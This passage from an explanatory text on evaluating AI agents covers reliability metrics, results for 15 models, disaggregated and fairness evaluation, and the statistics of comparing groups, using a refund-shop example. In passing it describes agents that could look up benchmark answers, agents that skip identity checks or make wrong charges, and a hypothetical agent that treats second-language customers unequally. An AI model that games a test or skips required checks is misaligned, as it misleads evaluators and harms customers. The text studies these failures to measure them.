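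*Discrimination* measures whether the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. It is the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence. A tie counts as half, so an agent that assigns confidence at random scores about 0.5.

The *Brier score*, in the form used here, combines the two:

P_brier = 1 − average of (c − y)²

Suppose two refund agents each succeed on 80 per cent of tasks. One reports 80 per cent confidence every time, while the other reports 95 per cent when it has succeeded and 30 per cent when it has failed.

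| Metric | Always reports 80% | Reports 95% or 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The second agent is less well calibrated but much more useful, because the shop can find all its failures by having people review every low-confidence refund.

A review on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, objects that the wording of the question can influence the confidence a model reports. Rabanser and colleagues reply that the alternatives require access to the model's internal calculations, labelled training data or a costly extra judge, which ordinary users of commercial models mostly don't have. That justifies testing self-reports, but the scores apply to a model asked in a particular way, and anyone who words the question differently may get different scores.

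### Frequency and severity of violations

The two safety metrics rely on GPT-4o as a judge, which can make errors like those of other judges. *Compliance* is the share of tasks in which the judge found no violation of a list of constraints, such as verifying the customer's identity and charging the correct amount. *Harm severity* covers only the tasks with violations. Each task gets the weight of its worst violation (0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high), and the score is 1 minus the average weight.

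An agent can improve and still get a lower harm score. Suppose it commits eight low-severity and two high-severity violations in 100 tasks. The average weight is 0.4 and the score 0.6. If the developer eliminates the eight minor violations, the average weight rises to 1 and the score falls to 0. The combined safety score avoids this problem by multiplying frequency by severity:

R_saf = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score)

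It rises from 0.96 to 0.98 in this example. It is not part of the overall average, which is the mean of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability.

### Results for 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used the 165 questions in GAIA's validation set and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the remaining 24 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them. A wrong answer key makes a confident, correct agent look overconfident, and calibration improved noticeably when they removed those tasks.

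The researchers ran each task five times. Where a model allowed it, they turned off the random choice of words, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences on busy servers. Agents that choose words randomly may be less consistent than these results suggest. The researchers also blocked three ways agents could find GAIA's answers, including copies of the test on the web, because an agent that looks up the answers would seem both capable and consistent.

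The tracker gives these ranges across the 15 agents, with both benchmarks combined:

| Group | Metric | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| | Types of action | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| | Order of actions | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| | Resources | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| | Environment | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| | Rewording | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 |
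| | Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| | Brier score | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| | Harm severity | 0.39 | 0.88 |

Accuracy ranged from 16.7 to 80.0 per cent, and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Every agent was more consistent in the types of action it chose than in their order. Most agents handled faults and changes of format well, but rewording lowered some agents' accuracy by a fifth or more. This difference may be partly because the fault test was mild.

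Calibration and compliance improved the most in newer models. On τ-bench, the newest models committed far fewer violations than older ones, and the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Discrimination, or how well an agent's confidence separates successful tasks from failed ones, improved on τ-bench but mostly worsened on GAIA. Even on τ-bench, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did better than chance, and only modestly. A shop using one of the other models couldn't choose which refunds to review by asking the agent how sure it was.

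Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task and so vary more. Another possible explanation for smaller models' outcome consistency is that they fail the same tasks every time.

The tracker's latest update added GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models. Reliability rose slightly on τ-bench, but on GAIA GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. As of late November 2026, the tracker had no results for later models. The results come from one agent program per benchmark. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence about one configuration may no longer be valid if the model, prompt or tool changes, so a shop would need to repeat the runs with the agent it actually uses.

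### Whether the scores are independent of capability

Rabanser and colleagues designed the metrics to be independent of accuracy, so that a more capable agent would not automatically seem more reliable. Across the tracker's 15 agents, the correlation between accuracy and the overall reliability score is 0.92. For the separate groups of metrics, it is 0.93 for predictability, 0.54 for consistency and 0.31 for robustness. A correlation doesn't prove that a metric is faulty, because developers may have improved accuracy and reliability at the same time, but the formulas create part of the connection.

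The clearest case is the Brier score, which is the only component of the predictability score. If an agent always reports 100 per cent confidence, its Brier score equals its accuracy. Solving more tasks would therefore make it more "predictable", even though it learned nothing about its own failures. An agent that always reports its true success rate, a, scores 1 − a(1 − a), which rises from 0.75 at 50 per cent accuracy to 0.95 at 95 per cent.

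That last formula also provides a better comparison, because it gives the score an agent could get by reporting its own average success rate for every task, without distinguishing between tasks. By the tracker's figures, 12 of the 15 agents scored below it, so they would have done better with this constant answer if they had known their average. The agent with the highest accuracy, 80.0 per cent, had a Brier score of 0.81, compared with 0.84 for the constant answer.

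Outcome consistency is connected to accuracy in a different way. Rabanser and colleagues write that dividing by the largest variance possible at a given accuracy separates consistency from capability. However, the corrected formula is the same as

1 − p(1 − p) / (1/4)

so it divides by ¼, the largest variance possible at any accuracy. An agent with an overall success rate of a therefore can't score below (2a − 1)². At 95 per cent accuracy the minimum is 0.81, while at 50 per cent it is 0. Very low accuracy also guarantees a fairly high score. The least accurate agent, with 16.7 per cent, had an outcome consistency of 0.80, which was higher than that of ten other agents. The lowest outcome consistency, 0.55, belonged to an agent with 50.3 per cent accuracy.

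The robustness ratio has the weakest link with accuracy, but equal ratios can mean different things. If rewording lowers one agent's accuracy from 90 to 81 per cent and another's from 20 to 18, both have a ratio of 0.9. Yet the first agent's failure rate almost doubles, from 10 to 19 per cent, while the second's rises only from 80 to 82. A weak agent may also succeed mainly on the easiest tasks, where rewording does little damage.

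These connections affect the main conclusion, that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. Reliability had less room to improve, since the least accurate agent already scored 0.69 for it and no agent could beat that by more than 0.31. Compared with that agent, the most reliable one had 70 per cent fewer failures and a reliability score 58 per cent closer to 1. Measured this way, the gap between progress in accuracy and progress in reliability is much smaller, although it doesn't disappear. In *New Paper*, their essay on the research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy without improving slowly. A straight-line projection would bring agents to full reliability in three years, though they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be as hard as the one before.

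The researchers agree that a capable enough model will be reliable, but only if its accuracy is close to perfect. In their essay, they put the necessary level at 99.9 to 99.999 per cent for high-stakes work without supervision. Their data support the more limited point that accuracy alone is an incomplete measure. Three agents with accuracies between 49.9 and 52.8 per cent had outcome consistencies of 0.55, 0.67 and 0.73. The three most accurate agents were within about one percentage point of each other in accuracy, but their scores for keeping to the same order of actions ranged from 0.63 to 0.78.

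Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that always fails the same tasks is easier to manage, because people can take over those tasks. But people can only do so if they can recognise those tasks. The evaluators repeat identical tasks, whereas a shop rarely receives the same request twice. If E's two failures have nothing visible in common, the shop can't predict from its perfect consistency which of tomorrow's requests will fail. To find out, the shop would have to test E on several refunds of each kind.

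The researchers also accept that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would score well on consistency but be of little use. They advise users to choose metrics that fit their purpose. The refund shop would want the same decision for the same request and an identity check before every payment, but it wouldn't need the same wording in every message.

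## Breaking results down by group, kind of task and stage

A refund agent that succeeds in 80 per cent of its runs might fail mostly on gift cards or with customers writing in a second language. Evaluators find such patterns through *disaggregated evaluation*, which means reporting results separately for each group of people, kind of task or stage of a run.

The best-known example is a study of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and grouped them by gender and skin type. They used the photographs to test commercial classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table gives the error rates in per cent.

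| Classifier | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Overall accuracy was between 88 and 94 per cent, which a company might have considered good enough to sell. But error rates reached 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. The largest gap between these two groups within a single product was 34.4 points, in IBM's. Face++ misclassified 16.5 per cent of darker-skinned people, and almost all of those it misclassified were women. Splitting the results by skin type alone would have hidden that difference between women and men.

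The overall figure also depends on who is in the test set. In IJB-A, an older collection of face images, 59.4 per cent of the people were lighter-skinned men and 4.4 per cent were darker-skinned women. If IBM's classifier kept its error rate for each group, its overall error rate on IJB-A would be about 5 per cent instead of 12.

*Gender Shades* includes a separate analysis of the South African photographs, because lower-quality photographs from the African parliaments could have caused some of the errors. The South African photographs were comparable in resolution to the European ones. The pattern of errors remained, and all of Microsoft's errors on these photographs involved darker-skinned women.

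### Choosing the groups, data and measures

*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes the choices behind such a study. In *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2022), Madaio, Egede and colleagues examined how these choices work out in practice. They interviewed managers from ten product teams at three technology companies and led design workshops with seven of the teams. In all, 33 people took part.

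Outside evaluators are more credible than the developer, but they can usually observe only a system's inputs and outputs, so they can't compare how often a refund agent checked different customers' identities. The developer can make that comparison and can also test the agent before release.

Evaluators can group an agent's results by kind of customer, kind of task, tool used or stage of the task. Barocas and colleagues recommend reporting results for combinations of factors as well as single factors. They also warn against guessing people's race or gender from observable traits, because the guesses may be wrong and people may object to the label. A shop that guessed customers' dialects from their messages would have the same problem, but it could group refunds by payment method without guessing.

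The teams in the workshops wanted advice from the people their products affected, but most had no process for getting it and relied on their own experience. They then ranked groups partly by how easily they could fix a problem, how bad the problem would look in the press, and which markets mattered most to the business. One participant said their team could quickly fix problems with British English, though Madaio and colleagues doubt that its speakers were especially badly served.

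Teams also had trouble finding suitable data. Existing datasets are cheap but often include too few people from small groups. Records from actual use reflect the customers but may not show which group each person belongs to. Privacy rules kept several teams from collecting that information, so they considered asking their own colleagues for data. One participant pointed out that this would cover only people who type and talk like the developers.

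Groups often differ in more than one way. If customers with gift cards also tend to have more complicated requests, the requests rather than the cards may explain their low success rate. Evaluators can hold the other factor constant or vary it in the same way for every group. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) takes the second approach, giving the same task to a simulated expert and a simulated non-expert so that differences in the tasks can't explain differences in their results.

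The choice of measure can determine whose problems an evaluation counts. A stricter identity check lets in fewer impostors but turns away more genuine customers, so the shop needs both error rates for each group. One team in the workshops built a system to detect fraudulent money transfers. Government auditors wanted it to be strict, while the transfer companies wanted it to block fewer clients. The team did what the companies wanted, which were its paying customers, and never consulted the people whose transfers the system might block.

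Even when everyone accepts a measure, the system that scores best on it may differ from person to person. *More checks make AI fairer* (Schwarz, 2024) gives the example of software that describes images and guesses the gender of the people in them. Blind users may want these guesses, while transgender users may not.

Evaluators can report a gap as a difference or as a ratio. If an agent wrongly refuses 1 per cent of refunds to one group and 10 per cent to another, the difference is only 9 percentage points, but the second group's customers are ten times as likely to be wrongly refused. Stating both rates lets readers work out both the difference and the ratio.

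### Differences between customers and between tasks

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested an agent built on GPT-4o, a model since superseded, with real people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each person carried out four of τ-bench's shop tasks with the agent. It succeeded in 50.6 per cent of tasks with white Americans who spoke Standard American English, and in 39.4 per cent with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1 and 33.4 per cent. The gap between the two groups remained statistically significant after the researchers allowed for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the task.

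The agent may not have caused the whole gap. The participants followed written instructions, and a task could fail because they misread them. When the researchers examined 45 failed conversations with people, they blamed the user alone for 62.2 per cent and the agent alone for 24.5 per cent. The groups differed in race as well as dialect, so the study can't separate the effects of the two.

Tests with simulated customers would have missed the gap. Seshadri and colleagues compared the agent's success rates with real and simulated customers at each level of difficulty. The average difference was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for AAVE speakers. Some of the difference in each group is probably chance, because the researchers used only five simulated runs per task to sort the tasks by difficulty. A shop can cheaply produce thousands of runs with simulated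 customers and still have a poor estimate of its agent's success rate with the customers it serves worst.

Differences between kinds of task can be even larger. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces SafeActBench, a set of 656 cases in areas such as customer service and healthcare. In the simplest kind, the agent only judges whether a proposed action should go ahead. In the others, it has to investigate and then take one action, several, or none. A program replays the log to check whether the agent had established every required fact before it acted.

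GLM-5.2, running in the agent software ZCode, judged 97.7 per cent of the proposed actions correctly. It succeeded in only 32.1 per cent of the cases that required it to investigate and take a single action, and in 12.1 per cent of those that required a chain of actions. Its overall score was 37.7 per cent with every case weighted equally, and 42.1 per cent with every kind of task weighted equally. A shop could not tell from either average that the agent is good at judging refunds and bad at carrying them out.

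### How many runs each group needs

Each breakdown leaves fewer runs in each *cell*, such as "gift-card refunds". If an agent succeeds at a rate p in n independent runs, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

At 80 per cent success, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 2.5 points either way with 1,000 runs and 11 points with 50. A shop with 1,000 runs, 50 of them involving gift cards, may therefore know its overall success rate quite precisely but know only that the rate for gift cards is between 69 and 91 per cent.

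Comparing two groups takes more runs, because both rates are uncertain. Suppose the true rates are 80 and 70 per cent, and the shop wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference with a test at the usual 5% level. The number of runs it needs in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 290

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For a gap of 5 points, between 80% and 75%, the number needed in each group rises to about 1,100.

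With 50 runs per group, the shop would have about a one-in-five chance of detecting the 10-point gap. The observed gap would have to be at least about 17 points to count as significant, so a shop that got a significant result would overestimate the true gap.

Published comparisons often have too few sessions in each group to show a reliable difference. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that users redid two of the 13 sessions in which the agent had got stuck (15 per cent) and none of the 14 that had gone smoothly, a difference that was not statistically significant.

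Groups can differ even when a study finds no significant difference between them. Among the younger participants in *Lost in Simulation*, success rates ranged from 41.0 to 49.2 per cent across the dialect and country groups, and the differences between countries were not significant. Reliably detecting a gap of 8.2 percentage points would take about 570 conversations per group, but the study had roughly 160.

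These calculations assume independent runs, but runs of the same task tend to have similar results. If a shop runs 200 tasks five times each, and results for the same task have a correlation of 0.5, its 1,000 runs contain about as much information as

1,000 / (1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5) ≈ 333

independent runs. To compare groups, it is usually better to add new tasks than to repeat old ones.

### Testing many cells at once

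Suppose the shop compares two agents on five concepts, for four groups of customers and at three stages of a run, which makes 60 cells. If the agents were identical, about three cells would still show a significant difference at the 5% level. If the tests were also independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 95%. Scores from the same trajectories are not independent, so the false alarms may cluster, but the expected number is still three.

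The shop can score the same trajectories again when it adds a concept, but it needs more runs when it adds a group of customers. At 290 runs per group, four groups require 1,160 runs per agent, and more if many runs never reach the last stage.

The simplest remedy is to choose a few important cells before looking at the results. Barocas and colleagues distinguish *confirmatory* evaluations, which test hypotheses stated in advance, from *exploratory* ones, which search for possible problems. They consider most well-known disaggregated evaluations exploratory. The shop could commit to comparing identity checks across its four customer groups and treat any other difference as a possible problem to test on new runs. Such follow-up tests are easier with agents than with many other systems because the shop can generate new runs whenever it wants.

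If the shop needs conclusions about all 60 cells, it can correct for the number of tests. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% significance level by 60, so a difference counts as significant only if its p-value is below about 0.0008. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the agents were identical.) The correction keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but detecting the 10-point gap then takes about 650 runs per group instead of 290.

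The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict. The shop sorts the 60 p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

pₖ ≤ 0.05 × k / 60

It then reports the k cells with the smallest p-values. On average, no more than about 5 per cent of the reported differences should be false, provided the tests are independent or related in certain ways. This suits a search for problems that people will investigate further, because a few false leads do little harm.

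Another approach is to let cells borrow information from each other. In a simple *partial pooling* model, the estimate for a cell is

w × cell's own rate + (1 − w) × overall rate, where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here τ is how much true rates typically vary between cells, σ² is the variance of a single result, and n is the number of runs in the cell. If the overall rate is 80 per cent, τ is 5 points and one cell has an observed rate of 60 per cent, the estimate of that cell's true rate depends on n. With 20 runs, the estimate is about 75 per cent, which attributes most of the shortfall to chance. With 500 runs, it is about 62 per cent.

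Barocas and colleagues describe regression models that work in a similar way and can also allow for repeated measurements and differences in the mix of cases, but they caution that these models often rely on strong assumptions. Partial pooling can also hide unfairness, because it pulls a small group's result towards the average even when the group is badly served. The shop should therefore publish each cell's raw counts beside the pooled estimates, and collect more runs for any small group that seems badly served.

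### Comparing later stages

To find out where runs fail, evaluators can divide them into stages. *I2O2I-Nav* (2026), a benchmark for agents that navigate from one building to another, defines the success rate at stage k as

Cₖ = Nₖ / Nₖ₋₁

where Nₖ is the number of runs that completed every stage up to k. If 100 runs start, 60 complete the first stage and 54 complete the second, the rates are 60 and 90 per cent. Multiplying them gives the overall success rate of 54 per cent, so small disadvantages at several stages can compound into a large one. The counts belong beside the rates, because 90 per cent of 60 runs is much better evidence than 90 per cent of ten. If no run reaches a stage, its rate is undefined, not zero.

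These rates have the same weakness as the execution rates of Chung and colleagues' website agents. Each agent's rate for a later stage covers only the runs that reached that stage. SafeActBench's single-action cases show how misleading this can be. In the table, the last column covers only runs in which the agent finished investigating and then acted. The middle column, calculated from the other two, gives the share of runs in which the agent did both.

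| Agent | Success (%) | Acted after finishing the investigation (%) | Success among those runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 in ZCode | 32.1 | 33 | 97.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Inspect | 49.6 | 60 | 83.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 60.3 | 60 | 100.0 |

GLM-5.2 looks better than DeepSeek-V4-Flash at taking the action, at 97.7 per cent, although it succeeded far less often overall. That figure is based on about 43 of the 131 cases in each round of testing, compared with about 78 for DeepSeek, and those 43 may have been the easier ones. Lin and colleagues conclude that agents usually act reliably once they have the evidence. Their figures support this conclusion for cases where agents got the evidence, but it may not hold for cases where they stopped or acted too early.

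Suppose that two refund agents, F and G, each receive 100 ordinary and 100 complicated requests, and that a run must pass the identity check before reaching payment.

| Agent | Ordinary: correct / reached payment | Complicated: correct / reached payment | Success at payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 95 / 100 | 48 / 80 | 79% |
| G | 90 / 100 | 11 / 20 | 84% |

F is better at both kinds of payment, by 95 to 90 per cent and 60 to 55 per cent, yet G has the higher rate at that stage because it rarely gets as far as paying a complicated refund. *Lost in the Funnel* (2026) gives a formula for this effect in systems that filter and rank items in several steps. In words, it is

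average among survivors = average among all + effect of the changed mix + effect of selection within each kind

If all of G's requests had reached payment and G had kept the same success rate for each kind, it would have succeeded in 72.5 per cent of them. The changed mix of requests adds the other 11.7 points for G, but only 1.9 points for F.

Comparing the agents separately on each kind of request removes the effect of the mix of requests. It doesn't correct for which requests of each kind reach payment, because the 20 complicated requests that G brought to payment may have been the simplest of the 100. The shop could compare the agents only on requests that both brought to payment, but this would leave out most of the complicated ones.

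A better test starts both agents at the same point, with a prepared log in which the identity check is already complete. Every request then reaches the payment stage. Neither agent wrote the log, so the agents may behave somewhat differently than they would after their own work.

Lin and colleagues ran a related test on 100 of their single-action cases. They gave the agents all the evidence and a proposed action, and asked only whether the action was permitted. GLM-5.2 in ZCode answered 99 per cent correctly, but succeeded in only 33 per cent of the same cases when it had to investigate and act for itself. All the proposed actions were permitted, so an agent that approved everything would have scored 100 per cent. However, GLM-5.2 also rejected all 24 faulty actions in a separate check. In a further experiment, the researchers included actions that the agent should block or postpone, and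 supplied the proposed action in both conditions, and the gap was only 13 points. Much of the original gap may therefore come from having to work out and carry out the action, not just from having to find the evidence.

Barocas and colleagues describe the same problem in face recognition, where software has to detect a face before it can identify the person. Evaluators who test identification only on detected faces won't notice if the software often fails to detect faces from a particular group. To find this out, they would have to count the people lost at each stage as well as the errors among those who remain.

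Even a correct count of failures at each stage doesn't show which stage is hardest. In *Embodied First Exam* (2026), a study of agents that control robots, the most common point of failure was usually the first stage, which is the only one every run reaches. The study also ranked types of stage by failure rate on all but one of its test suites, then checked the ranking on the remaining suite. The order held for 55 per cent of pairs of stage types, which is close to chance. A shop can't assume that the hardest step for other people's agents will also be the hardest for its own.

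A run may also visibly fail long after the mistake that caused the failure. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) examines 47 runs by coding agents, estimating the chance of success at different points by letting the agent continue from each point several times. The decisive step came a median of 28 per cent of the way through the run. If a refund agent opens the wrong order early and pays the wrong amount at the end, a shop that only counts failures by stage will try to fix the payment step.

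## Conflicting criteria, and fairness across several stages

After breaking its results down by group, a shop has to decide which differences are unfair. Reasonable measures of fairness can give opposite answers about the same system, as they did in a 2016 dispute over COMPAS, an American program that predicts reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black people high risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same for both groups, since about the same share of the people rated high risk in each group went on to reoffend.

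Both claims were true. Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that COMPAS could not meet both Northpointe's standard and ProPublica's, because 51 per cent of the black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39 per cent of the white defendants.

### Why equal precision and equal error rates conflict

Suppose a shop uses a program to flag fraudulent refund requests. Four numbers describe its results for one group of customers:

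- The *base rate*, p, is the share of requests that really are fraudulent.
- The *precision*, or positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of flagged requests that really are fraudulent.
- The *false negative rate* (FNR) is the share of fraudulent requests that the program misses.
- The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of honest requests that the program flags.

Out of N requests, pN are fraudulent, and the program correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Dividing the number of false flags by the (1 − p)N honest requests gives Chouldechova's relation:

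FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. The table shows this for 1,000 requests from each group.

| | Group with more fraud | Group with less fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent requests | 500 | 200 |
| Fraudulent requests flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Honest requests flagged | 100 | 40 |
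| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 100 / 500 = 20% | 40 / 800 = 5% |

An honest customer in the first group is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in the second, although the program finds the same share of fraud in both groups and its flags are equally likely to be correct. The conflict disappears if the program never flags an honest request, because both false positive rates are zero.

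Otherwise, the shop has to let at least one of the three measures differ between the groups. Equalising the other two can make the third much worse. In the COMPAS data, lowering the false positive rate for black defendants to the rate for white defendants, while keeping precision equal, would have meant missing about 70 per cent of the black defendants who reoffended. Chouldechova suggests it may sometimes be better to give up equal precision, for example by using a different cut-off score for each group. Even a small difference in precision allows a much wider choice of error rates.

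The cost of unequal error rates depends on what happens to the people whom the program flags. Chouldechova considers a simple sentencing rule that gives high-risk defendants the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who don't reoffend, the average difference in sentence between the groups is

(maximum − minimum) × (FPR of one group − FPR of the other)

With a range of 0 to 12 months and a gap of 20 percentage points, that is 2.4 months.

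All these calculations depend on knowing the true base rates. The COMPAS data miss crimes that lead to no arrest, and in the statistics Chouldechova cites, American police solved only 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes. If the police are more likely to catch offenders from one group, the measured gap between the groups' base rates will be larger or smaller than the real one. A shop that investigates one group's refunds more closely would have the same problem with its fraud figures.

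### The same conflict in probability scores

The fraud filter gives a yes or no, but many programs give a probability. For these programs, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a parallel result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They considered three conditions. The first is that scores are calibrated within each group, so that 30 per cent of each group's requests with a score of 0.3 are fraudulent. The second is that fraudulent requests have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that honest requests do too. All three can hold only if the program predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate.

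A short calculation shows why. Let y be the average score of fraudulent requests and x the average score of honest ones, each the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

p × y + (1 − p) × x = p

Rearranging gives

x / (1 − y) = p / (1 − p)

The left side is the same for both groups, so p must be too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x = 0 and y = 1 and the fraction on the left is undefined.

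Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a system can come close to satisfying all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The same result applies to human decision-makers. Almost any way of assigning risk scores is therefore open to a reasonable charge of bias, so researchers could no longer expect a single measure to settle whether a system is fair.

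### What carries over to other evaluations

The arithmetic applies to any classifier, including a judge that looks for violations in trajectories. The judge described earlier detects 80 per cent of missing identity checks and wrongly reports a missing check in 4 per cent of the other runs. Agent A skips the check in 4 of 100 tasks and agent B in 40. The judge's error rates are the same for both agents, but about 93 per cent of its reports about B are correct and only 45 per cent of those about A. A shop that suspended an agent after a fixed number of unchecked reports would therefore treat A too harshly.

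The theorems concern imperfect classifiers and groups with different base rates, so they don't show that any two properties of an agent must conflict. They don't rule out an agent that checks every customer's identity, protects every customer's data and pays every refund correctly. Nor do they prevent Agent C, which completed 99 of 100 refunds but skipped 30 identity checks, from adding the missing checks. Some properties do conflict in practice, as refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones often do, but evaluators have to measure whether they do.

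Two scores can also conflict because of how evaluators define them. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Fair in Mind, Fair in Action*, test models that both interpret and generate images. One part of their benchmark rewards a model for showing groups equally often in each occupation, and another rewards it for matching real statistics. If 90 per cent of the people in an occupation are women, no set of images can do both. The designers therefore treat fairness as a set of trade-offs and use 60 detailed metrics in three dimensions. They still calculate a final score, based on the metrics' combined distance from their ideal values. Two models can be equally far from the ideal for opposite reasons, so a developer needs the separate metrics to know what to change.

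### Fair outcomes and fair procedures

The measures in the COMPAS dispute all concern *outcome fairness*, or how a system distributes its decisions and errors. *Procedural fairness* concerns how the system reaches its decisions. Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues brought this distinction from research on organisations into machine learning in *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018). They observed that people may object to a decision because of the information used to make it, for example if the information is private, unreliable, irrelevant or about something the person couldn't choose.

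They defined the process fairness of a set of features (pieces of information that a program uses) as

number of people who consider every feature fair to use / number of people asked

Suppose ten customers judge a fraud filter. Nine accept the use of past refunds, eight accept the age of the account and five accept the postcode. Depending on how these opinions overlap, between two and five customers accept all three features, so the score is between 20 and 50 per cent. Adding another feature can lower the score but never raise it.

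Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked 200 American crowdworkers about nine features in the COMPAS data, and did the same for 30 features in records of people New York police had stopped. For each feature, the workers said whether using it was fair, whether it would be fair if it made the predictions more accurate, and whether it would be fair if it led to more false accusations against one group. The last two questions matter because knowing the effect on outcomes can change people's opinion of a procedure. On both datasets, the researchers could choose features that most people accepted and lose little outcome fairness, but they lost some accuracy.

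However, a list of features doesn't show what a program does with them. Wang, Huang and colleagues make this criticism in *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025) and use a different measure. They match similar people from two groups, estimate how much each feature contributed to each person's result, and test whether the contributions differ between the groups. The score is the test's p-value, and a value near 1 counts as fair. This is questionable because a test on only a few pairs may miss a real difference and make an unfair program look fair.

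In experiments on one artificial and six real datasets, Wang and colleagues found that fair procedures led to fair outcomes when the data were unbiased. When the data favoured one group, a procedure that favoured the other could cancel the bias and produce equal outcomes. Training a program to give equal outcomes on biased data tended to produce this kind of procedure.

A refund agent could behave similarly. It might ask customers who write in a second language for extra proof of purchase, which makes some honest ones give up, and then approve doubtful requests more readily from those who remain. These customers could then have the same approval rate as everyone else, and only the trajectories would show the difference in treatment. To check for this, the shop can send the agent the same request in two styles of writing and compare the steps it takes, since an agent built on a language model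 has no short list of features with visible weights to inspect.

Whether equal outcomes excuse unequal procedures is a moral question. If past records understate how trustworthy a group is, favouring that group may correct an injustice. An honest customer who has to provide extra documents may still object, and it doesn't help her that the agent was lenient with someone else. Reporting scores for both outcomes and procedures lets people see what they are disagreeing about.

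### Small differences over several stages

A whole process can fail a fairness standard that every stage meets, because small disadvantages compound from stage to stage. One such standard is the four-fifths rule from the 1978 American guidelines on hiring. As Wang and colleagues describe it, every group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

Suppose a refund request has to pass an identity check, a fraud filter and a final decision. At each stage, 90 per cent of the remaining customers from group X pass. The rate for group Y is 81 per cent, nine-tenths of X's rate.

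| | Group X remaining | Group Y remaining | Ratio at this stage | Ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 | | 1.000 |
| Identity check | 900 | 810 | 0.9 | 0.900 |
| Fraud filter | 810 | 656 | 0.9 | 0.810 |
| Final decision | 729 | 531 | 0.9 | 0.729 |

Each stage meets the four-fifths rule, but the process as a whole fails it. With three stages, each ratio would have to be about 0.93 for the whole to pass, and with ten stages about 0.98.

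These figures count everyone, whether or not they deserve a refund. Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Pipelines*, consider only people who deserve a positive decision. If one group's chance of passing is (1 + ε) times the other's at the first stage and (1 + δ) times at the second, the overall ratio is

(1 + ε)(1 + δ)

This holds only if both stages count the same people as deserving. Bower and colleagues point out that the first stage often has a different standard. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups could do a job well, but 90 in one group and 60 in the other have a polished résumé. A company interviews everyone with a polished résumé and hires every capable person it interviews. Each stage is fair by its own standard, yet capable people in the second group have only two-thirds of the first group's chance of getting a job. Similarly, the shop should measure how many genuine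 customers pass the identity check, since counting only those who upload a readable document would leave out the people the shop turns away unfairly.

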